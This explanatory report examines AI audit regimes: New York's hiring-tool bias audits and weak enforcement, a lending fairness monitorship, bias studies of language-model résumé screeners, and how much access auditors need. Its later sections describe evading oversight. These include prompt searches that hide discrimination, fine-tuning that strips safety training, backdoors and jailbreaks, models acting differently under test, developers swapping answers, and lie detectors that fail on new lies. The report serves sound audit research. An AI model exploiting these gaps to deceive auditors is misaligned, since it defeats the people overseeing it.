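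The required ratios also leave out age and disability. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over software that automatically screened out older applicants. A New York bias audit could have missed that. Even if the law required a ratio for disability, a single figure for all disabled applicants could hide the fact that a speech-analysis tool rejects people who stammer, if it treats most other disabled applicants well.

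An applicant also can't use the ratio to decide whether to ask for a human reviewer, because nobody has to publish the same figures for human decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The tool could be fair and still pass candidates to a biased interview panel.

### Credit: looking for a less discriminatory model

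In lending, analysts can measure the difference between groups and also look for a model that would reduce it. They first test whether the lender's model has an adverse impact on a protected group. If it does, they build alternatives, for instance by dropping some variables or penalising unequal approval rates during training, and check whether any of them predicts repayment about as well with smaller differences between groups. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. Under disparate-impact doctrine, a lender must adopt it if it reasonably meets the lender's legitimate business needs.

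The best public record of such a search concerns Upstart, whose machine-learning models evaluate and price consumer loans. The models used unconventional data, including information about applicants' higher education. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center told Upstart that this could disadvantage communities of colour. Although no law required it, the three parties then agreed to bring in an outside monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, which worked with the firms Sentrana and BLDS.

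The monitor published four reports, from Relman Colfax's *Initial Report of the Independent Monitor* (2021) to a final one in March 2024. It found no quantitative evidence that any variable in the model was a close proxy for a protected characteristic such as race. But it did find lower approval rates for Black applicants, and an alternative model that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the gap, according to Relman Colfax's summary. Checking only for proxy variables would therefore have missed the disparity. Upstart responded that unequal approvals were "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

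Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis. According to Relman Colfax, the monitor's third report, in September 2022, therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same search to its current model and future updates instead of adopting that alternative.

The monitorship ended in a disagreement over what counts as comparable performance. The monitor argued that nobody can know exactly how accurate a model will be, and that the comparison should allow for that uncertainty. For example, the current model might wrongly predict repayment for 10.0% of borrowers and the alternative for 10.2%. If a fresh sample of borrowers could move either figure by half a point, the gap is weak evidence that the alternative is worse. A lender could answer that even a small loss of accuracy is expensive over enough loans.

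Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected the proposed alternative model, claiming that it would reduce accuracy too much. Upstart offered its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate the company's claims about it, according to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI*. Three years of outside work showed that a fairer model was probably available, a much more useful finding than an impact ratio. But the monitor could only make recommendations, and the parties had no agreed rule for how much accuracy a lender must give up.

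### How many New York audits can anyone find?

Wright and colleagues ran the first large search for posted audit reports. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked at the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report. The sample over-represented employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

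Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found more audits. By early November 2024, they had collected 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits (they counted each tool and position separately). They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

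The audits were hard to track over time. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, even though the law requires an audit every year. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier results. The city keeps no public collection of the reports.

The published results look mostly reassuring. Wright and colleagues counted nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 (elsewhere they report that 96% were above 0.8, which doesn't quite match). Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings can be reconciled because the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, and an audit counts toward the 53% if even one of its ratios is below 0.8.

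Neither figure is a fair estimate for hiring tools in general, because employers decide what to publish. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, although they could not establish why the employer removed it.

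### Failures of scope and employer discretion

When researchers find no audit on an employer's website, they usually can't tell whether the employer broke the law. The employer might not use an automated decision tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially" assist its decisions, or might have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they emailed employers to ask about it, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

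Two companies can use the same software and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies to them, because that depends on how much weight each says it gives to the score. During rule-making, civil society groups asked the city to remove this "substantially assist" test, but the city kept it, as industry commenters wanted. A rule based on what the software does, such as ranking applicants, would be much harder to avoid.

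The law also gives employers a reason not to publish their audit results. It sets no minimum ratio, but it makes employers publish the figures that a plaintiff would need to start building a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination suit can cost much more. The fine is also unlikely if the city rarely checks for violations. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client with a poor result to keep it private.

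These are failures of the law's design, and better auditors would not have fixed them. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs in order to comply, which the law's supporters might welcome. But nobody measured how fair its human recruiters are, so it is unclear whether the change reduced discrimination.

### Failures of auditing

Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for the audit, but vendors often hold the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted sharing it, and that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers made it harder to obtain. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data for a proper audit.

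The auditors disagreed about what independence meant. Some thought they could both audit a client's tool and advise on fixing it, while others thought an auditor should only assess. Many had existing relationships with the companies they audited. Some employers had used another of their own departments to do the audit and called that independent. Two interviewees contrasted this with financial auditing, where the Sarbanes–Oxley Act bars a company's auditor from selling it certain other services.

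Some auditors also calculated the ratio differently. Dividing by the highest selection rate can't give a ratio above 1.0, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined had at least one ratio above 1.0, mostly because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

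The audits did some good inside companies. Several auditors said the law led clients to keep better data or discuss responsible use of AI. One described clients who first insisted they had sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted that their tool had a problem. This evidence comes from people who sell audits, and it shows changes in clients' attitudes but not in whom they hired.

### Failures of enforcement

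In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a report on how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and judged the city's system ineffective. DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law, had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

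According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells these audits. The problems were only potential because the city had not fully investigated them. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the exercise could not show how many others had ignored the law.

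When DCWP's reviewers checked the 32 companies, they didn't use the agency's formal enforcement workbook or ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help, though both were available.

DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received very few. State auditors called the city's 311 helpline to test the process, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Even a working helpline would uncover few violations, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to call.

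Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the state auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

### The city's reply and later changes

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because DCWP receives few complaints and overlooks most potential problems in the audits it reviews, so it would not expect to see much evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, staff training, better reviews of bias audits, checks on whether employers renew the audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

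However, the department declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations that the state auditors identified. This leaves the largest gap in enforcement open, because employers that publish nothing are also the least likely to attract a complaint.

The department's resources have since grown. In September 2026 its new commissioner, Sam Levine, announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). DCWP also issued a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that harm consumers or workers. Its biggest recent success, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, was over delivery workers' pay, not hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a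 study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to New York State law that expressly recognises disparate impact as a basis for employment discrimination claims, which the state's courts had largely accepted already. An employer that keeps using a tool after an audit shows a large difference between groups now takes a clearer legal risk, and has one more reason not to publish the audit.

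Connecticut drew on New York's law for its own statute on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, but it requires written notices instead of bias audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers have a reason to test their tools even without an audit requirement.

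## Do the hiring and credit rules fit a general-purpose model?

The auditor of a résumé screener knows what the tool is for, but a frontier model has no fixed use, and its developer may never learn what most customers do with it. The proposed AI Civil Rights Act is a good test of whether hiring and credit rules can fit such a model, because the Act defines its terms broadly and places duties on developers as well as deployers. Those rules work fairly well for a screener built on a frontier model, but badly for the model itself. They barely cover some of the dangers that frontier audits are meant to address, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

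### The bill's terms, clause by clause

The U.S. Senate bill regulates "covered algorithms", a term that includes software that makes or assists a consequential decision, or supplies information integral to one. The same model is therefore a covered algorithm when a recruiter asks it to rank applicants, but not when the recruiter asks it for a recipe. That makes sense for the recruiter but is awkward for the model's developer, who must evaluate the model before release, when no customer has used it yet.

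A "consequential action" is one likely to materially affect access to something important, or its cost or terms. The bill lists twelve fields, and the FTC could add more. The maker of a hiring tool would have to evaluate it for one field, but a frontier model could plausibly be used in all twelve.

Under the bill, a company that designs, customizes or substantially modifies an algorithm is a developer if the algorithm is "intended or reasonably likely" to be used for consequential decisions. A frontier company could therefore have a developer's duties even if it never intended its model to screen job applicants. A popular model has millions of users, and some of them will almost certainly use it that way.

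The bill doesn't specify how common a use must be to count as reasonably likely. Read broadly, it covers nearly every capable general-purpose model, including free ones whose makers have no customers to ask about use. A narrow reading would leave out frontier companies and put the duties on whoever builds on their models. If nobody else counts as the developer, the bill treats the deployer as one, so someone is always responsible, but it may be an employer that knows nothing about the model's training.

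The developer's evaluation covers any "expected" use, which is a different test from whether a use is reasonably likely. A frontier company might accept that hiring is a reasonably likely use of its model but record very few expected uses, and so evaluate very little.

The rules on training data do not work at all for a frontier model. The auditor must describe each type and source of personal data and the legal authority for using it, and the developer must ensure that the data suits the context in which customers will use the algorithm. These requirements are workable for a lender that trained a credit model on its own loan files, but a company that trained on a large part of the public web could not usefully list its sources of personal data, and no dataset can suit thousands of unrelated contexts.

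The duty to describe precursor algorithms fits much better. The auditor must describe any other algorithm "incorporated into the development" of the one under review, even if that algorithm has no role in consequential decisions. An auditor of a résumé screener would therefore have to describe the frontier model it is built on. However, the screener's vendor may know little about that model beyond what the model's developer has published.

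The bill partly addresses this by requiring developers to give deployers the information they need to comply. A developer must also either cooperate with the deployer's auditor or commission an independent assessment of its own policies and practices. A frontier company would probably choose the second option, so the vendor's auditor would get a report on policies but couldn't test the model. If the frontier company doesn't count as a developer, it has no obligations to the vendor under this clause.

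The ban on knowingly offering an algorithm for unevaluated uses would be hard to apply. A frontier company could comply most cheaply by forbidding those uses in its terms of service. Filters could catch an obvious request to rank tenants, but they would have trouble catching a request to summarise ten rental applications, even though the summaries could influence the landlord just as much. The word "knowingly" also gives the company a reason not to study what its customers do, although courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

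In a disparate-impact claim, the bill presumes that the parts of a covered algorithm are inseparable unless the company shows that they can be analysed separately. This presumption suits layered systems well because, while it holds, a rejected applicant would not have to prove whether the model, the vendor's settings or the employer's prompt caused the difference between groups.

### A résumé screener made from a prompt

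Suppose a logistics company rents recruiting software from a vendor, and the software sends each résumé to a frontier model run by a third company. A recruiter at the logistics company describes the company's culture in a prompt, asks the model to score each résumé from 0 to 100, and tells it to recommend only the top tenth of applicants. The recruiter has created an automated decision system in a few minutes without writing any code.

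Each of the companies can see only part of it:

| Company | What it knows | What it usually cannot see | What it could have had audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and methods, the model's internals, its own bias tests | The applicants' race and sex, who got an interview | How the model treats matched résumés under many different prompts |
| Software vendor | Its own built-in instructions, the model version, scores across its customers | The model's training data and internals, how each hire turned out | The default settings, and whether a new model version changes the scores |
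| Employer | Its prompt, the job, the cutoff, who got an interview | The vendor's built-in instructions, the model's training | Selection rates by group, whether scores predict job performance, and whether changing the name on a résumé changes its score |

The employer is in the best position to calculate New York's impact ratio, but it has no past selections to count when it first uses a new prompt. New York lets a first-time user rely on an audit of other employers' data. Those employers probably wrote different prompts, so in effect they used different screeners. The Senate bill would make pooled audits harder, because its contract terms would stop a vendor from combining data from different customers. This would protect privacy but also limit the vendor's ability to spot patterns across its customers.

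Under the Senate bill, the employer would probably be a developer as well as a deployer, because writing the prompt "customizes" the algorithm. The vendor would clearly be a developer. The frontier company's position would remain uncertain, but if it did have duties, it could not use a contract to pass them down the chain. Vendors already face legal risk under existing discrimination law. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

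The law should rely most on an audit of the employer's screener, because that audit is closest to the decisions that affect people. But a small employer can't retrain the model and may struggle to pay for an audit. The model's developer can correct a fault once for thousands of screeners, so it should have the model tested under a wide variety of realistic prompts and publish the range of results. The vendor should do the same for its default settings.

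### What controlled tests have found

Researchers usually test for hiring bias by giving a model matched résumés that differ only in details that suggest race or sex, such as the name. Gao and colleagues did this with 14 models. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to one applicant at a time. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles. In each pair, one profile had a name typical of Black Americans and the other had a name typical of white Americans.

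GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. This was slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in an earlier field experiment with large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by roughly 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The gap differed even within Meta's Llama family, at 3.01 points for a small model and 0.16 for a larger one.

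These gaps are small, but the prompt was plain and identical every time. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied prompts more like a real employer's. They began with simple tests in which instructions not to discriminate had kept bias close to zero. They kept those instructions and added a company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

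Gaps in interview rates then rose to as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. For Mistral Small, an open-weight model, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. Those gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but a racial gap returned when the researchers also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or sex, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed the problem.

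The logistics company's prompt contains a description of its culture and a demand for the top tenth. The study doesn't show how large the gap would be for that company, because most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description and newer models may behave differently. Marks also works at Anthropic, which makes one of the tested models. But the study shows that an auditor needs to test the employer's own prompt.

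New York's impact ratio might not reveal a 12-point gap in selection rates. If a screener selects 62% of one group and 50% of another, the ratio is 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule of thumb. If it selects 22% and 10%, the gap is the same but the ratio is 0.45, which fails.

The direction of the bias isn't consistent across studies either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised résumés to test models in a Singaporean context. The only clues to ethnicity and gender were details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for explanations sometimes increased the bias, whereas Karvonen and Marks found that reasoning removed bias in one setting. A rule requiring developers to correct for a known bias in one direction could therefore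 make some screeners worse.

### Why one audit cannot clear the whole chain

The clearest example of an apparently unbiased result that didn't hold up comes from lending. In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names, so an auditor who compared only these approval rates would have reported no bias.

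The researchers then had a second model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-associated names without openly telling the model to discriminate by race. On applications not used in the search, the most harmful instructions produced approval rates of 37.6% for white-associated names and 10.0% for Black-associated names. The weakest of the four searches produced rates of 19.6% and 17.8%. Retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's 12 billion parameters also created a large gap and cost less than a dollar in computing. These results show that equal treatment under one prompt doesn't guarantee equal treatment after the prompt or the parameters change. Because the attacks were deliberate, they don't show how often an honest lender would cause such a gap by accident.

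*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), another mortgage study, conflicts with the equal approval rates in the first part of that experiment. It tested the interest rates that five models would set and found racial differences when the prompt stated the applicant's race. These differences were generally smaller when the prompt included more financial information, but in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, extra detail made the gaps larger. The kind of detail may explain the contrast, since facts about a borrower help to settle the decision and a description of company culture doesn't.

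A bad result for the underlying model also doesn't mean that everything built on it will do as badly. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgages, models were far more likely to classify a payment as foreign if the sender had a non-English name. The average gap was 58.3 percentage points. Software that the researchers built around the models reduced it to 33.1 points, which is still a very large gap.

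Some apparent discrimination comes from the test itself. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, made nine models choose between two résumés and got a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 in a comparison with Anglo applicants, which looks like severe discrimination. The models also tended to pick whichever résumé came first. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination vanished. When the models scored applicants separately, any common effect of ethnicity was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. An auditor should therefore test a screener in the format the employer uses.

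Even if every employer audited its own screener, the audits might not reveal that the same people were being turned away everywhere. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Each model chose between pairs of applicants in 76 occupations. The paper counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models would pick that person less than half the time.

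The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications, which isn't discrimination. But the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Bone and colleagues used the kind of forced choice that Chen and Xiao criticise, but they balanced the order of the résumés and also tried individual ratings.

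Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standardised bias audits that measure how closely different firms' biases match. The Senate bill would create a public FTC repository of evaluations and assessments, which could help. But researchers could compare the reports only if the auditors had used similar tests, and the bill doesn't prescribe any.

### From group differences to rare disasters

An auditor of a hiring tool knows what to count. Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Some of these harms are common enough to measure, but the most severe are rare or have never happened, and people disagree about how to detect them in advance.

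An impact ratio works because every applicant is an observation and the most-selected group provides a comparison. An audit of whether a model might help someone make a nerve agent has no such comparison group. The auditor also can't wait for a year of outcome data, as New York's law allows for hiring tools, because the outcomes would be attacks.

The auditor can test the model instead, but a set of tests with no failures is weak evidence against rare failures. If the model fails at a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so the auditor can rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the model could still fail once in every 1,000 relevant requests, or 10,000 times in ten million. The auditor would need about three million clean tests to lower that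 limit to one in a million.

Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but an attacker will search for the one phrasing that works, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Failures also vary in severity. One working plan for a biological attack matters more than a thousand slightly unhelpful answers, and there is no agreed way to combine the two into a single score. The auditor also has to consider other evidence, such as how well the company protects the model's weights and whether its safety staff can stop a release.

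The Senate bill ties its definition of harm to consequential actions, which leaves most of this out. A lawyer might argue that a ransomware attack on a power company qualifies, because it affects access to electricity and involves coercion, one of the bill's tests for harm. But the bill doesn't require the auditor to examine the security of the model's weights or the company's ability to control a model it uses internally. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

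Auditing for frontier risks differs from auditing for bias partly in degree. Biases are open-ended too, because nobody can test a general-purpose model under every prompt an employer might write. But auditors can at least agree that a model fails if it scores the same résumé differently under a different name. For many frontier risks, they still have to agree on what would count as a failure in a test and how many failures are too many.

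### What to keep and what to redesign

The rules on who does the audit and what happens to the report would mostly work for frontier developers, but the rules that assume a stable product with a known purpose would not.

| Feature of the hiring and credit rules | Carries over? | What a frontier audit would need |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | Yes | Broader expertise, including in security |
| Review before release | Mostly | An earlier start, before the company relies on the model internally |
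| Retained records | Yes | Model versions, prompts and test conditions as well as results |
| Public summary | Yes | Omission of details that would help attackers |
| Fixed use | No | Tests across many uses, plus separate audits of high-stakes applications |
| One metric | No | Several kinds of evidence and a stated level of confidence |
| Annual cycle | No | New reviews when the model or its safeguards change significantly |

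## How much access does an auditor need?

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know how differently a hiring model treats two groups mostly needs to send it more queries. An auditor who suspects that a company is replacing the model's answers needs to see inside the model or run it without the company's help. Both also need documents and logs, because no test of a model can show what the company did about the results. Legal texts grant auditors "necessary" or "appropriate" access but don't specify most of these details.

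### What each kind of access is for

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (outputs only), grey-box access (some internal information), white-box access (everything inside the model) and "outside-the-box" access (information about how the company built and uses it). Each kind helps with different questions:

| Access | What the auditor can do | A question it helps to answer |
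|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send inputs and read the replies | Does the model score this résumé lower under another name? |
| Output probabilities | See how likely each possible reply was | Was the decision close? |
| Activations and weights | Read and alter the model's internal calculations | Does the model rely on information that its replies never mention? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on new examples | What could the model do if somebody removed its safeguards? |
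| Documents, logs, training data and staff | Check what the company did and why | Did the company test the version it sells, and did it leave out a bad result? |

A company can make even outputs-only access much more useful. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it could switch off the filters around the model, show the model's written reasoning, or supply a "helpful-only" version without the safety training. If the ordinary model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the auditor can use this added access to learn whether the model is unable to or its safeguards are stopping it.

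Auditors can need far fewer queries if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of answering "yes" to a question it should refuse. An auditor who sees only replies would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes", but an auditor who sees the probabilities would have to ask only once. The saving is smaller for long replies, because the same harmful plan can be worded in countless ways, each with its own probability.

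White-box access lets an auditor read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way from an input to a reply. The auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to check whether the activations contain information about, say, an applicant's race, and can then alter them to see whether the decision changes. White-box access also includes gradients, which show how a small change in any of the model's numbers would change its output.

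Fine-tuning matters because safety training is often shallow. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid it. An auditor should therefore try fine-tuning the model if customers can do so or someone might steal the weights.

Access to documents also varies. At the lowest level that Charnock and colleagues describe, a company only states whether its internal results conflict with the auditor's, as OpenAI once did for METR. At the highest, it hands over its full test reports and red-teaming transcripts. An auditor with only the company's statement can't tell whether the internal tests were any good.

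People use these labels inconsistently. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean partial information about the inside of the model, such as output probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, uses it to mean the logs, prompts and records of tool use that a business holds when it deploys somebody else's model. An auditor who negotiates "grey-box access" could therefore expect probabilities and receive logs, so a contract should list the items the auditor will receive.

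### The argument against outputs alone

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot do a rigorous audit. Their main reason is that a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Guessing finds common faults but has proved unreliable for jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training). A backdoor that responds to one odd phrase could go undetected through a million ordinary queries.

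An auditor with access to a model's gradients can calculate which changes to the input bring the model closer to failing. The resulting inputs are often gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. The auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, which is called a latent-space attack. If the model still behaves safely, the auditor has better reason to think that no input will make it fail.

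Internal access could also help to show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With outputs alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which it didn't. But if no probe can identify the user's politics from the model's activations, the model probably can't tailor its answers that way. This would be much stronger evidence, although the probes could also have failed because they were too weak.

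Outputs also don't show which part of a system produced them. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the reply. The model's own explanations are unreliable, as Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests showed.

Outside-the-box information makes all of this testing easier and better targeted. Getting fine-tuning to work properly can take weeks of adjusting settings, and the developer's own code saves the auditor most of that effort. If the auditor knows which tests the company has already run, it can run different ones. If it knows that the company trained a model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, it knows which biases to look for.

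The evidence for this argument is a survey of research techniques, not a comparison of real audits done with and without access. Some of the clearest results come from image classifiers, and gradient-based attacks are harder on language models because words, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts. Researchers designed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using openly available models, then tried them on the closed ones. Outsiders can therefore get some of the benefit of white-box access without the developer's cooperation.

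*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because documents and code describe a system, whereas queries show how it actually behaves. Queries also work on any kind of model and expose fewer secrets. This is compatible with the other paper's argument that black-box access isn't enough.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues made a more direct comparison by having teams of auditors search a language model for a hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that a team with the weights and training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but it is one contest over one objective. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training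 data, the result doesn't show which made the difference. In another study that Goyal and colleagues cite, lie detectors that could read a model's activations did only slightly better than those that couldn't.

### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much internal access, more queries and more computing power each help an auditor. They trained probes to do three audit tasks with different combinations of these resources, running each combination 64 times. If a probe with many queries and no internal access scores as well as one with few queries and full access, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

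| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | Decide whether a reported answer really belongs to the query | Decide whether a reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
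| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and a larger probe | Internal access | The hidden layer closest to the output |

A hidden layer is one stage of the calculation between input and output, and access to it means access to its activations. In each task, the auditor got access to the layers nearest the output first.

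The probe estimated the fairness gap, a number between 0 and 1, for classifiers it had not seen in training. With reasonably large probes, more queries lowered the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe lowered it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More internal access lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

An auditor can measure the gap in approval rates between two groups from the model's outputs alone, because the gap is the difference between two averages of those outputs. The main difficulty is sampling error. Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of one group and 40% of another. If the auditor queries 50 random applicants from each group, the standard error of the measured gap is about 10 percentage points, as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 from each group, it falls to about 1 point. Access to the model's activations would be a poor substitute for those extra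 applicants.

In the second task, a dishonest developer received a query and returned the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to detect by choosing a similar input on which the model made the opposite prediction with about equal confidence. They measured the probe's performance by its AUROC, which is the chance that a random manipulated answer scores as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

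A probe given only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and so retains some information about which input the developer actually used. With more access, extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely did.

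These gains bring the average score to only about 0.69, well short of reliable detection, although the average includes probes with very little data. How much access the auditor needs also depends on how careful the cheat is. When the researchers simply swapped in the nearest input that had the opposite prediction, the model's prediction for it tended to be uncertain, and the raw score alone was enough for almost perfect detection.

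The third task used real language models and a public collection of their honest and dishonest replies. In the main test, a reply counted as a lie if a prompt had told the model to deceive and the model then gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input did not include that prompt. Access to one hidden layer raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

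More data partly made up for missing access. Without access to any hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised a probe's score by about 0.17, to 0.90. A probe with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035. Scores also varied widely between models. A probe that used only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a regulator who set an access rule after testing Gemma might require too little access for Mistral.

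### More access did not always help with unfamiliar lies

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three kinds of lie that were not in the probes' training data. In the first, a model denied knowing something when the user stated a harmful purpose. In the second, under similar pressure, it chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. In the third, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself.

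With full access and the most training data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For lies about which answer the model would choose, Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than chance. Probes for this kind of lie scored highest with word probabilities and slightly lower when also given hidden layers. More training data usually lowered scores on unfamiliar lies too, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average for probes with hidden layers.

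The probes probably learned signs of a particular situation, such as a prompt telling the model to lie, rather than signs of lying in general. Probes given more detail fitted that situation more closely. This is a serious problem for an auditor, who doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing should also report which kinds of lie it has been shown to catch.

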